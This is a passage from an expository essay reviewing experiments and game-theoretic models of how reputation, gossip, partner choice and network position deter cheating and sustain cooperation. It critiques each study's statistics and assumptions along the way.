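None of these differences is significant, and cooperation varied more between the universities than between the conditions. In rounds 30 to 35, about 50 percent of choices at Stanford were cooperative in both conditions. At Berkeley, the figures were 28 and 35 percent, with the higher figure probably from the fully informed groups. The published table lists 35 percent under the other condition, but its column headings contradict the paper's text and seem to be swapped.

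The experiment could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points in cooperation. If cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points between groups, 13 groups in each condition give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only when it is at least 11 to 17 points. In an earlier test of the model, Rapoport and colleagues found about 19 points more cooperation with information, though they reported no significance tests. The experiment makes an effect that large unlikely, since Corten and colleagues calculated that five groups would be enough to detect it.

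Corten and colleagues suggest that accidental defections may have spread distrust faster in the informed groups. That could explain lower cooperation later on, but not why information failed to help at first meetings. They also suggest that people may have learned from results instead of planning ahead. In that case, information should strengthen whatever happens early, raising cooperation in some groups and lowering it in others. Towards the end, cooperation did vary more among the informed groups at Berkeley (p = 0.05). At Stanford the difference was not significant (p = 0.21) and came from one unusual group.

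The informed subjects may have had too much to follow. Rapoport's subjects played one game per round and saw only what their current partner had done before. Corten's subjects played two games per round and could also see what their partners' partners had done, so they could tell whether a defection was revenge for an earlier one, which may have made them more forgiving.

Another possible reason is that, in the model, people who remember only their own games can already deter each other from defecting. An open-ended game that lasts 40 rounds on average has a continuation probability of w = 0.975, far above both thresholds.

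The design is also very different from a one-shot encounter. Any two people met in about 16 of the 40 rounds, so victims had many chances to retaliate in person, whereas Anna has none. The result suggests that news about third parties adds little when people can already make a strong threat to retaliate themselves. First meetings are closer to Anna's situation, but 64 percent of pairs had met by the end of the second round, when there was hardly any record to look at, and they could expect to meet about 15 more times.

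### When people can change partners

Unlike real customers, who can stop buying, Corten's subjects could not refuse to play. If Clara had been in one of these groups and had seen Boris cheat Anna, she could have punished him only by cheating him too.

In *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015) let participants change partners. The 243 participants played in groups of 17 to 25 for 25 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Everyone began with four neighbours and chose one action for all of them each round. A cooperator earned 7 points from each neighbour who cooperated, and a defector earned 10. Neither earned anything from a neighbour who defected. After each round, participants could break links and propose up to five new ones, which the other person could refuse. The researchers varied how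 many of each participant's past actions everyone could see.

| Past actions shown | Cooperative choices | Share of possible links in place at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 85% |
| 1 | 49% | 61% |
| 3 | 58% | 61% |
| 5 | 59% | 61% |

Cooperation fell from about 50 percent to about 20 percent over the game when players couldn't see each other's past actions, but stayed roughly level when they could. Players were more willing to accept a link from someone who had cooperated often, and they gave extra weight to the most recent action. When five actions were shown, someone who had cooperated three times but defected in the latest round was about as welcome as someone who had cooperated only twice, including in the latest round.

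Information about how people treated others can't account for all of the rise from 24 to 49 percent. When the screen showed no past actions, players knew how many of their neighbours had defected but not which ones, so they lacked information about their own dealings that everyone in Corten's groups had. And because each person treated all neighbours alike, players who knew how a neighbour had treated them learned nothing more from seeing how that neighbour had treated others. The display gave them third-party information mainly about people they might link to next.

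In *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan (2015) also let people choose their partners, but separated reputational knowledge (what people know about each other's past actions) from social knowledge (what they know about who is linked to whom). When everyone's reputation was visible, cooperation was higher and the network became denser and more clustered. On its own, seeing the network made little difference to overall cooperation.

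When people could see both, the most cooperative formed their own community. They cut ties with less cooperative members and turned down their requests to reconnect. According to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*, each interaction in this community was worth 23 percent more than one in the less cooperative community.

In Gallo and Yan's experiment, clustering grew as people used reputations to choose their partners, which complicates Coleman's claim that closure creates trustworthiness. Someone who saw only the finished network might conclude that closure had made its members cooperate. Corten and colleagues raise the same possibility when they ask why closely connected groups outside the laboratory often seem more cooperative.

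Information should probably matter more when people can leave. A defector in Cuesta's game lost 10 points a round whenever a cooperative neighbour dropped him, and a bad record made it harder for him to find another. Leaving also doesn't look like cheating, so Clara can punish Boris by leaving him without damaging her own record. But the quality of the information may matter more than how quickly links can change. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World*, found that uncertainty about reputations had the larger effect on cooperation.

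The payoffs also matter. In Cuesta's game, a cooperator lost nothing by keeping a defecting neighbour. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting, so a cooperative person has a stronger motive to leave. Cuesta and colleagues suggest this is why an earlier experiment with similar rules produced more cooperation than theirs. *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* reports that cooperation stayed at about 60 percent in one other experiment with changeable links and began above 80 percent in another.

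### Varying information and partner choice separately

Testing whether the freedom to leave explains the different results requires varying it separately from information, as Corten, Buskens and Rosenkranz did in a chapter of *Advances in the Sociology of Trust and Cooperation* (Buskens, Corten and Snijders, 2020). They reused the 26 groups from the earlier experiment and added 29 in which people could refuse to play with a partner. If either person refused, both received 30 points, less than they would get from mutual cooperation but more than from mutual defection.

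In some of the new groups, people saw only their own results. In the others, they also saw the games of everyone they were still linked to. If they refused a partner, they could no longer see what that partner did in other games.

Among people who saw only their own games, the option to refuse partners lowered cooperation (p = 0.01). No other difference in overall cooperation was significant when the researchers combined data from the two universities. At Berkeley, groups that could refuse partners cooperated more if they also had information, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.08).

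The overall cooperation rate also includes pairs who chose not to play, and many did, so the drop doesn't mean that people cheated more. The share of possible links still in use fell quickly until about round 12 and ended near 30 percent, with or without information. When both partners agreed to play, they cooperated slightly more often than people who had no choice, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.45). In the informed groups, the corresponding difference was larger and significant (p = 0.03). However, it could arise even if nobody changed their behaviour, because people who leave defectors play more of their remaining games with cooperators.

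Being able to refuse also made cheating less costly. Someone whose partner walked away got 30 points a round, whereas a partner who stayed and retaliated would have left him with 20. For two people who meet in every round, the lowest w that supports cooperation therefore rises from 1/2 to

(60 − 40)/(60 − 30) = 2/3.

In Cuesta's game, players earned nothing from a lost link. The two studies therefore differ in how much leaving hurts the person left behind. The same consideration made Clara's custom worth less to Boris if he could easily replace her. The 2020 results suggest that giving players information and a way to leave without losing much does not reliably raise cooperation. They don't show what information would do if losing a partner greatly reduced a player's earnings.

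Buskens and colleagues also found that groups that cooperated more in the first round cooperated more over the whole game. They take this as evidence that people learn from experience. It could also mean that some groups happened to contain more cooperative people.

In an online experiment by Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, by contrast, almost everyone cooperated in nearly every condition where participants could change their links, including one meant to exclude reputations. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018), in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, replied that this condition did not show cooperation emerging without reputation. They argued that people need some knowledge of past conduct to keep cooperation stable, but that which kind of reputation they see makes little difference. If they are right, people who know how their partners have treated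 them and can leave those partners may have little need for reports from others.

### Paying for information in a trust game

In a trust game, the trustor can always refuse to trust and keep her money. *Investments in and returns on network embeddedness* reports a trust game experiment with 342 participants in Utrecht. Two trustors, here called Clara and David, each played three games with the same trustee, Boris. If a trustor refused to trust Boris, both players got 30 points. If the trustor trusted him and he honoured that trust, both got 50. If he abused it, that trustor got nothing.

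The computer made each trustee either opportunistic, with 100 points to gain from abusing trust, or friendly, with nothing to gain from it. Only the trustee knew his type, but everyone knew the chance of a friendly trustee, which was 5, 20 or 40 percent. In an isolated game, a trustor who expected opportunists to cheat would find trusting worthwhile only if that chance was above 30/50, or 60 percent.

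In some games, the researchers decided whether the trustors could see each other's results. In others, the players could buy this link before they began. Either the trustors could pay 20 points each, if both agreed, or the trustee could pay 40.

Trustors offered to pay for the link in 49 percent of 912 decisions, and it formed in the 24 percent of games where both trustors offered. Trustees paid for it in 26 percent of 456 decisions. Opportunists bought the link almost as often as friendly trustees (25 percent of the time compared with 29 percent), so buying it was a poor sign overall that a trustee was friendly. Friendly trustees bought it significantly more often than opportunists only when 40 percent of trustees were friendly.

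The table shows how many percentage points higher trust and honesty were when the researchers imposed a link. The last column covers only opportunistic trustees, because friendly ones honoured trust 99 percent of the time anyway.

| Chance that the trustee is friendly | Increase in trust | Increase in honoured trust |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 30 |
| 20% | 22 | 40 |
| 40% | 2 (not significant) | 19 |

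These effects are large compared with the overall rates in this analysis, where trustors trusted in 65 percent of games and opportunists honoured that trust 67 percent of the time. Links that players could buy raised trust by about 10 points more than imposed links did, but did not make trustees significantly more honest overall.

The researchers counted only games in which the trustor had not yet seen the trustee abuse anyone's trust, which may exaggerate the effect on honesty. If Boris cheats Clara once, his later games with both Clara and David drop out of the comparison when the two trustors are linked, but his games with David stay in when they are not. The linked games therefore include fewer trustees who have already cheated. This difference, rather than deterrence, could explain some of the increase in honesty.

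Raub and colleagues expected investment in the link to be most common when the trust problem was neither small nor large, but trustors offered to pay about half the time, whatever the chance of a friendly trustee. The link seldom earned back its cost. When trustors could buy it, it cost 20 points and raised their earnings by 14 to 26 points each. Opportunistic trustees gained at most 21 points from a link that cost them 40. People were no more likely to buy the link where it earned more, so some may have bought it out of curiosity.

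Information may have worked better here than in Corten's groups because it was easier to interpret. A friendly trustee almost never abused trust, so a single abuse almost proved that Boris was an opportunist. Trustors who had seen him abuse trust trusted him in only 8 percent of later games. A defection in a prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret because it might come from greed, revenge or fear of being cheated. Information may also have mattered more here because each trustor met Boris only three times, which gave her less chance to discipline him alone.

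### Gossip and fines

In these experiments, the computer reported what people had done, but in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) let people report it themselves. They recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a four-round public goods game. This game resembles a prisoner's dilemma with several players, because contributions benefit the group but each person earns more by keeping their money.

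Some participants could send notes about a group member to that person's future partners. Some could fine group members, paying 1 point for every 3 points taken away. Some could do both, and others could do neither.

| | Option available | Option unavailable | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average contribution per round** | | | |
| Gossip | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.051 |
| Fines | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.234 |
| **Total earnings** | | | |
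| Gossip | 64.3 | 55.9 | 0.002 |
| Fines | 55.2 | 65.0 | < 0.001 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that gossip may be more effective than punishment, but the evidence for its advantage in raising contributions is weak. The effect of gossip just misses the usual threshold for significance, and it differs from the effect of punishment by only 0.44 points. Based on their test statistics, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Fines also seemed to work better in the last two rounds, and a longer game might have favoured them more.

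The difference in earnings is much clearer, but it partly follows from the rules. Notes were free, while spending 1 point on a fine destroyed 4 points in total. Gossip would compare less favourably if passing on information took effort or made enemies.

Participants then played a trust game in which nobody could gossip or fine. Those who had been able to gossip earlier sent their partners more money (7.9 points compared with 6.4) and returned a larger share of what they received (40 percent compared with 32 percent). The earlier game may have led them to expect better of other people or to cooperate out of habit, but fear of new gossip can't explain the differences.

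### When information has helped

Few experiments have varied information about past conduct in larger groups. For *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, Tsvetkova (2021) searched for studies of repeated games in networks of at least ten people and found ten studies. She used data from nine to study inequality, so her analysis doesn't estimate an average effect on cooperation. She notes that several studies of pairwise games, but not all, have found more cooperation with reputations.

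One experiment in her collection comes closer to Anna and Boris's situation. Bolton and colleagues had groups of 16 people play a trust game with a random partner in each of 30 rounds, so any two people met about twice on average. In some groups, but not others, people could see their partner's whole record. Frey, Buskens and Corten count this among the experiments in which information raised both trust and honesty. Similarly, Nesterov reports in a Durham University thesis that ratings and written reviews both raised cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas with random partners, and that reviews raised it more.

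Some recent studies use artificial participants. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) applies such agents to Feinberg, Willer and Schultz's experiment on gossip and exclusion. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a population of self-interested language-model agents in which gossip could sustain cooperation if the agents read each other's messages before acting. These agents learned from human writing, which may include accounts of the original experiments, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do.

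The table compares the experiments with human participants that involved accurate records.

| Experiment | Meetings between the same two people | Could someone refuse to deal? | Did information raise cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corten and colleagues | About 16 | No | No significant effect |
| Buskens and colleagues, groups with partner choice | Up to about 16 | Yes, and both were paid 30 points | No significant effect overall |
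| Cuesta and colleagues | Up to 25 | Yes, but a lost link paid nothing | Yes, but players without it could not identify defectors |
| Utrecht trust game | 3 | The trustor could | Yes |
| Bolton and colleagues | About 2 | The trustor could | Yes |

Information has raised cooperation most clearly when people had little experience of their partners and could refuse to deal with someone who had a bad record. It has not clearly helped when the same people met many times and either had to keep playing or were paid well for leaving. The number of meetings matters in the way Raub and Weesie's model predicts, but the experiments differ in several ways at once. In addition, every experiment in the table where information clearly helped people who met only a few times used a trust game. Nesterov's result suggests that information can also help when both sides can cheat.

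## Does the number of shared contacts matter, or their position?

Several models suggest that what matters is not only the number of shared contacts but also who else they know and whether they can talk to each other without going through the cheater. In a real network, news of a fraud starts with the victim and may reach only some of the cheater's other customers, whereas a computer in the laboratory can report it to everyone at once. The earlier calculation, which compared kqv with g, considered only the number of shared contacts because it gave each one the same weight.

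### A seller who knows his customers' friends

*Availability of Better Data on Communication Networks can Undermine Community Enforcement* (Campbell, 2018) models an outsider who deals with n insiders. In each period, a randomly chosen insider decides whether to deal with him. If they deal, the outsider earns 1 by being honest or 1 + g by cheating. If he cheats, the victim and the victim's direct neighbours never deal with him again, while everyone else carries on as before. If Boris is the outsider and the insiders are his customers, every neighbour of a victim is a contact he shares with the victim.

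Let x be the number of people in the victim's neighbourhood, including the victim. By cheating, Boris loses a fraction x/n of his future trade. Campbell's published condition for honesty is

δ > 1 − (x/n)/(1 + g).

This condition demands more patience than it should. It comes from comparing 1 + g with (x/n)/(1 − δ), a total that values today's honest deal at x/n, as if Boris didn't yet know whether a customer from this neighbourhood would turn up. But the customer is already there, and an honest deal today is worth 1. Only later deals should be multiplied by x/n. Boris then gains g today and loses x/n on average in each later period, so a single fraud does not pay if

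(δ/(1 − δ))(x/n) ≥ g,

or δ ≥ g/(g + x/n). The table compares the two conditions for 100 customers and g = 0.5.

| People who would leave (x) | Lowest δ, published condition | Lowest δ, direct condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

If δ is the chance of another period, the direct condition requires Boris to expect at least five more deals if ten people would leave, but fewer than two is enough if thirty would. The published condition puts these minimums at 14 and 4. The two conditions agree only if all the customers would leave. Since both minimums fall as x rises, the error in the published condition doesn't affect Campbell's general conclusions.

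The number of contacts matters here only as a share of Boris's trade. Ten people are 10% of 100 customers but only 1% of 1,000, and with 1,000 customers the direct threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.98. If the victim is someone like Anna, who was never coming back, x counts her contacts but not her.

### How one exposed customer exposes another

Suppose Boris has four customers. Clara knows David, Eva and Felix, but those three don't know each other, so the network is a star with Clara at the centre. Let g be 0.5 and δ be 0.49, which makes all of Boris's future trade worth 0.49/0.51 = 0.96.

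If Boris cheats Clara, all four customers leave and he loses 0.96. If he cheats David, only David and Clara leave, and he loses 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 he gains. He would therefore cheat David, and Eva and Felix for the same reason. All three can foresee this, so they refuse to deal with him. Clara's three friends then have no trade to withdraw if he cheats her, so he would lose only her business, worth 0.24. She therefore refuses too, and all trade stops.

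Campbell shows that the same unravelling can happen in any tree, a network in which only one path connects any two people. In a tree, either everyone is safe from the outsider or nobody is.

One more link can stop the unravelling. If David and Eva get to know each other, Felix is still exposed, but Clara, David and Eva each have two neighbours who still trade with Boris. If he cheated any of them, he would lose three customers, worth 0.72. Campbell concludes that mutual friends help because they make this kind of unravelling less likely.

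This is also possible without triangles. Four links could instead join the four customers in a ring, where no two neighbours share a friend. Cheating any customer would again drive away three, and now Felix would be safe too. Boris would still do better to be honest even if he could then cheat the one customer who hadn't heard. In this model, a customer's safety depends on how many of their neighbours are safe enough to trade.

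Boris's honesty also depends on whether he knows which customer is Clara. Suppose he knows that his customers form a star but can't tell which of them is Clara. A fraud against a random customer would drive away 2.5 people on average, worth 0.60, so he is honest with everyone. This remains true if he allows for later frauds against customers who haven't heard about the first one. David, Eva and Felix are safe because, as far as Boris knows, any of them could be Clara, and both he and his customers are better off if he never finds out which one she is.

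Better information can also make a seller more honest. Campbell gives the example of four people who all know each other, two of whom each have one further friend. The average neighbourhood has 3.67 people, fewer than the group of four, because the two outlying friends lower the average. For some values of δ, a seller who knows only the average would cheat any customer, while one who can tell the customers apart would deal honestly with the central four.

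Online complaints give sellers this kind of information. Campbell suggests that a business has more reason to placate a customer with a million followers than one with a hundred. A company page where all customers can read each other's complaints removes this difference, because every complaint reaches the same large audience.

Campbell's customers punish by a fixed rule, but one of them might prefer to keep buying from Boris after he cheats a friend, if her other neighbours are enough to keep him honest with her. Campbell acknowledges this and suggests that people might give up the trade out of loyalty to the friend. The argument that closed groups make punishment credible was meant to work without such a sacrifice.

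### When the cheater controls the news

Campbell's outsider can't stop his customers from talking to each other, but someone inside the network might be able to. In *Whom can you trust?*, King (2019) studied what happens when an insider can.

In King's model, everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner, news travels through the network, and everyone then meets a second random partner. A report crosses each link with probability p and can travel only up to a maximum number of links. A few people are bad types who always do as much harm as they can. Anyone who hears that a partner has cheated assumes he is a bad type and refuses to deal with him, so an ordinary cheater risks losing the benefit of his second meeting. People will pass on news about others but not about their own cheating.

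In King's examples, a player who cheats a cooperator gets 1.15 instead of 1. The second meeting is worth 0.5 to each of two ordinary people who have heard nothing bad about each other, and the discount factor is 0.95. If bad types are rare, honesty is the better choice when the chance that the second partner has heard about the cheating is at least 0.15/(0.95 × 0.5), or about 32 percent.

For eight people in a star with p = 0.5, the table gives the chance that a cheater's second partner knows what he did, counting only the most direct route for each report. King's method also counts roundabout routes, which would raise the last two figures.

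| Cheater | Victim | Whom the victim can warn | Chance that the next partner knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Someone at the edge | Nobody | 14% |
| Someone at the edge | Someone else at the edge | The centre, and the others through the centre | 39% |
| Someone at the edge | Centre | Everyone else directly | 57% |

The 14 percent is the one-in-seven chance that the person at the centre meets the same victim again. The other seven all know him, but they can reach each other only through him, and he won't pass on a complaint about himself. They therefore expect him to cheat, so they defect against him. The seven can cooperate with one another because he will pass on their complaints about each other.

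Counting shared contacts can be misleading when one player can reach them only through the other. Suppose Anna has met Clara and David at Boris's parties but can contact them only through him. A survey might count them as two shared contacts. But if Boris cheats Anna and doesn't pass on her message, neither Clara nor David will hear about it. In the earlier formula, q is then zero, so kqv is zero however many such contacts they share.

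The contacts can protect Anna only if she can reach them without going through Boris. In the star of eight, if the centre cheats someone at the edge, the chance that his next partner knows about it is 14 percent. A link between that person and one other person at the edge would raise the chance to 21 percent, which is still too low to deter him from cheating. If all seven people at the edge formed a ring, the chance would be at least 39 percent, which is enough.

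King proves more generally that someone cannot cut other people off from each other if every two of his contacts either know each other or share a contact besides him. Coleman's closure meets this condition, but so does the looser square at the start. Clara and David don't know each other, but both know Anna, so Boris can't stop news from passing between them.

King found that, on a line of eight people, those in intermediate positions (the second, third, sixth and seventh) could cooperate with the most partners, while the two at the ends could cooperate with no one. People at the ends are too easy to cheat. With p = 0.5, their complaints have at most a 28 percent chance of reaching the cheater's next partner, even if the cheater is at the far end and can't block them.

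The two people in the middle of the line can block too much of the news about themselves. If the fourth person cheats the third, the victim can warn only the second and the first, and the cheater's next partner has a 25 percent chance of knowing about it. If the seventh person cheats the second, the news can travel most of the way along the line, and the chance is 35 percent. When King recalculated the example as if people couldn't suppress news about themselves, each of the middle two gained three more partners.

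The people in the middle do have the advantage of hearing the most about everyone else, so they are the most likely to recognise a bad type in the second meeting. King therefore distinguishes between being trusting, which depends on hearing about others, and being trusted, which depends on others being able to talk about you.

These results assume that everyone knows the whole network and meets partners at random. King suggests that people at the centre could make themselves more trustworthy by inviting their own contacts to witness their deals. They would also have more to lose from cheating if they were likely to meet the same victim again.

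### Triangles with the number of links held fixed

Adding triangles to a network often adds links too. *Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed* (David-Barrett, 2022) separates the two by simulating networks of ten agents, each with exactly four links. There are 59 such networks in which all agents are connected, directly or indirectly, and their average clustering coefficients range from 0 to 70 percent.

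One randomly chosen agent always cheated. The other nine cooperated with anyone they didn't believe to be a cheater. An agent came to believe that another was a cheater after being cheated by it, or when enough of the friends it still trusted believed so. David-Barrett measured how many interactions it took before cooperating gave a higher payoff than cheating.

In more clustered networks, the cheater fell behind after fewer interactions. When clustering was above about 30 percent, he fell behind before he had met each of his contacts once.

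The simulation can't show whether closure has any effect beyond that of the number of shared contacts. Every agent has four links, so the average number of contacts that two linked agents share is exactly three times the clustering coefficient. The 59 networks therefore range from 0 to 2.1 shared contacts per link, and 30 percent clustering corresponds to 0.9. The simulation does show that agents with the same number of contacts cooperate more easily if they share more of them.

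Clustering has this effect because agents deal only with their own contacts. A victim's friend can therefore use a warning only if that friend is also linked to the cheater. In Campbell's model, everyone deals with Boris, so all of a victim's friends can punish him whether or not they know each other.

The simulated agents don't choose their strategies. The cheater keeps cheating even when it no longer benefits from doing so, and nobody lies when gossiping. The results show when a habitual cheater would do badly, which is easier to establish than whether someone like Boris would be deterred.

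### Triangles without reputation

If people have no reputations, shared contacts can make cooperation harder. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Graphs with Large Girth* (Manshadi and Saberi, 2011) models people who don't remember what anyone did and don't plan ahead. From time to time, one of them copies a neighbour, slightly favouring neighbours who are doing well.

Suppose everyone has four neighbours, and that helping a neighbour lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 6. Eva is deciding whether to copy Clara, who helps all her neighbours, or David, who helps nobody. If Clara and David have the same neighbours, they receive the same help, but Clara loses 4 by helping, so David does better and Eva is more likely to copy him. If they have different neighbours, Clara may do better, because people in this model copy those next to them and so helpers tend to cluster. If Clara has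 one more helpful neighbour than David, she is ahead by 6 − 4 = 2.

Short loops in the network give defectors access to the same helpers as cooperators. Manshadi and Saberi found that defection spreads faster in networks with many loops of three or four links. They also proved that cooperation has an advantage if every loop has at least seven links and the benefit of help is large enough compared with its cost. If each person has four neighbours, the benefit must be more than 5.3 times the cost. Two neighbouring cooperators in a large population of n people then have a greater than 2/n chance of converting everyone, where 2/n is their chance if people copy each other at random.

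The advantage is tiny because the theorem applies only if people almost entirely ignore payoffs. In a population of 100, payoffs would influence fewer than one decision in 100 million. The proof establishes the direction of the effect but gives no reason to expect it to be noticeable.

The contrast with David-Barrett's simulation still helps explain what triangles do. In both models, they bring a defector into contact with people who know each other. This helps the defector if those people have no memory and hurts him if they can warn each other. David-Barrett notes that experiments with people fit this pattern, since clustering alone does not necessarily promote cooperation but can when people are able to build reputations.

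### Whose word is worth having

In the models with gossip, every friend's report is equally informative. Volvovsky (2020), in *Revisiting Economic Action and Social Structure*, argues that a report is more informative if the listener knows that the speaker judges conduct by the same standards. Almost everyone agrees on what the seller of a used car should disclose, so ratings from hundreds of strangers may tell a buyer more than one friend can. But partners developing a new product can't specify in advance what each should do in every situation, so if one accuses the other of failing to cooperate, an outsider may not know whether to call it cheating or a misunderstanding.

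People who are close in a network are more likely to share such standards, partly because people befriend others like themselves. A shared contact could therefore be more useful than a public rating in complicated dealings but add little in simple ones. If so, Anna would learn more from Clara about whether Boris is a reasonable business partner than about whether he sends the stones he promised.

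### Trust games between people with friends in common

Economists at Harvard tested whether people with more friends in common trust each other more. They asked pairs of students to list everyone they both knew and report the number. The students then played a trust game in which one of them, the sender, received $15 and could pass any part of it to the other. The experimenters doubled whatever the sender passed on, and the recipient decided how much to give back.

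Among the 92 pairs in the analysis of sending, senders who had ten more friends in common with the recipient sent 31 cents more, with a 95 percent range from 32 cents less to 94 cents more. Recipients who had ten more friends in common with the sender returned a share of the money that was 2.6 percentage points larger, with a 95 percent range from 0.7 points less to 5.9 points more. Neither result is statistically significant. How long the two students had known each other predicted both the amount sent and the share returned somewhat better.

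The experiment had little chance of finding more trust, because 71 percent of senders already sent the full $15. The money returned is a better test of whether shared friends keep people honest, but the way students were paired weakens it. The researchers did not randomise the number of common friends, and students who arrived together could play together, so those with many friends in common were often friends themselves.

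Facebook made it possible to measure mutual friends without asking anyone. In *Trust and the Strength of Ties in Online Social Networks*, Bapna, Gupta and colleagues (2018) built an application in which users played a similar game with their Facebook friends. Each sender had $10 for each of three randomly chosen friends and decided how much to send to each. The researchers tripled the money, then picked one of the three at random to complete the game. They used three recipients because, in pilot tests, people who knew each other well tended to collude.

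In the 77 completed games, the share of the sender's friends who were also friends of the recipient had no significant association with the amount sent (p = 0.98). This estimate is so imprecise that, judging by its p-value, a share ten percentage points higher could go with anything from about a sixth less money to a fifth more. Senders did send more to friends with whom they had exchanged more public messages.

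Bapna and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts users into two groups as it estimates the effects. Among users with fewer Facebook friends, a larger share of mutual friends was associated with more trust. Among users with many friends, the only measure associated with more trust was having appeared together in a photograph. They suggest that people with long friend lists accept almost anyone, so a mutual friend on Facebook may be someone neither player really knows. That is plausible, but they looked for the difference only after finding no overall effect, and 77 games is a small sample to split into two groups.

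Choosing the recipients at random prevented senders from picking the people they trusted most, but it did not separate the effect of mutual friends from the effects of the rest of the relationship. A recipient who shares forty friends with the sender may be a former classmate, while one who shares two may be someone the sender met on holiday. Bapna and colleagues say that their design can't establish causes.

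### Position in Indian villages

Chandrasekhar and colleagues' experiment, which paired Indian villagers at random, comes closer to testing cause and effect. They also randomised whether anyone enforced the agreements, so they could check whether a partner's place in the network mattered more without enforcement. Besides the gap between close and distant pairs, they found that people behaved more cooperatively without enforcement when their partner was more central in the village network.

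This fits the models, in which cheating a well-connected person is riskier because that person can warn more people. But central villagers may also be more respected or better liked, and random pairing doesn't separate their position from these qualities.

The experiment also did not vary the number of shared contacts by itself. Two people who are two steps apart have at least one contact in common, but they might have ten. Random pairing made this number vary by chance, but pairs with more shared contacts could also differ in affection, kinship and the likelihood of future dealings. The finding about close pairs therefore supports an effect of closeness, but it doesn't show whether a second or tenth shared contact has any effect beyond that of the first.

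A related experiment kept the number of third parties at one and varied how central that person was. In *Network Centrality and Informal Institutions*, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2015) ran trust games in 40 Indian villages, and in some games a third villager could punish the players. Punishers at the 75th percentile of centrality, who were better connected than three quarters of villagers, raised the efficiency of the dealings by 21 percent compared with punishers at the 25th percentile. The researchers attributed two fifths of this effect to information and three fifths to enforcement.

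Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2014) reported in *Social Structure and Institutional Design*, an earlier version of the research, that the gain was largest when the two players were socially distant and could not sustain efficient dealings on their own. Caste, wealth, gender and elite status did not explain the results. For two people like Anna and Boris, this suggests that a well-placed third party can help considerably more than a poorly placed one. But these third parties observed the deal themselves and, in some games, could punish, whereas Clara would have to hear about it from Anna.

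## Will people pass on gossip, and will it be true?

In the original example, Anna gains nothing by telling Clara or David that Boris cheated her, because she will never deal with him again. She may tell Clara anyway, out of anger or just for something to talk about. But *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that a victim can also have a selfish reason to keep quiet.

### Why a victim may hide the fraud

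Suppose for now that Anna, Boris and Clara are all regular partners who meet in pairs at random times, as in Ali and Miller's earlier model. Cheating at stake x again brings x + x² instead of x, and two people who rely only on each other can stay honest at stakes up to 10.

Gossip seems to allow cooperation at higher stakes. Suppose that victims always report a fraud when they next meet the third person, and that both then shun the cheater for good. This threat would keep all three honest at stakes of up to 13.2, the same limit as when news spread through conduct.

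Suppose they deal at 13.2, Boris cheats Anna, and Anna then meets Clara, who has heard nothing. If Anna tells her, they both shun Boris from then on. They can then deal only with each other, so they have to lower their stake to 10. This is worth 10 to Anna today and 100 in future, or 110 in all. If Anna says nothing, Clara will deal honestly at 13.2, and Anna can cheat her for 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188. Clara will never trust her again, but Anna still does better by keeping quiet and cheating her.

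The same is true at any stake above 10, because x + x² is then more than 110. Anna therefore reports the fraud only at stakes where each pair could have cooperated without gossip. Ali and Miller prove that a larger group doesn't help. They consider someone who, since last meeting one partner, has been cheated by all the others. Telling that partner the truth would leave this person with a single relationship, so the argument about Anna and Clara still applies.

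Anna is happy for Clara to punish Boris. The problem for Anna is that once Boris is shunned, he can no longer punish her. Anna has therefore lost one of her two reasons to treat Clara well, and Clara doesn't know it.

In this model, Ali and Miller assume that people can hide past dealings but cannot invent or alter them. They point out that allowing lies would only give people more ways to mislead. Anna and Boris also don't argue about who cheated whom, because both want Clara not to know.

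The result depends on people being able to hide that they met. If Clara knew that Anna and Boris had done business on Tuesday, she could ask Anna what happened, and Anna's silence would show that she was hiding something. Ali and Miller suggest that traders could sign a dated document before each deal and lodge it in a public register. This would work only if the traders could also prove how the deal went, because otherwise Anna and Boris would both say that it had gone well.

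If Anna deals with Boris only once, his cheating doesn't deprive her of a partner who could punish her later, so she has no such motive for silence. But the person she tells can have that motive. Suppose Clara, David and Boris are regular partners, and Anna tells Clara that Boris cheated her. If Clara shuns Boris for good, she has less reason to be honest with David and may prefer to cheat him before he hears about the fraud. Permanent ostracism can therefore keep the story from spreading beyond the first person who hears it.

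### What forgiveness changes

If Boris can eventually return, Anna still has something to lose by cheating Clara. In an online appendix, Ali and Miller work out such a scheme for three people. Once the other two both know that Boris has cheated, he can redeem himself through penance in a deal with one of them. The stake is high enough to cancel his gain from being readmitted, so the prospect of forgiveness doesn't tempt him to cheat.

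At a stake of 13.2, Anna's honest dealings with Clara, including today's, are worth about 145 to her, which would not be enough to stop her from taking the 188. But her dealings with Boris after his return are worth another 126, for a total of 271, and he may also make his redemption payment to her. She now does better by telling Clara the truth.

Ali and Miller could not extend this scheme to four or more people, because it becomes too hard for everyone to know who is guilty. For larger groups they use a simpler rule, in which others shun a cheater until a random signal ends the punishment. They prove that this rule does better than permanent ostracism if people are patient enough or the group is large enough.

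The improvement can be small. With four people and the same values as before, their formulas give a highest stake of about 10.6, compared with 10 without gossip. To reach it, the group has to exclude a cheater for an average of about 67 meetings with each partner. A shorter exclusion would bring Boris back sooner but reduce the penalty for cheating.

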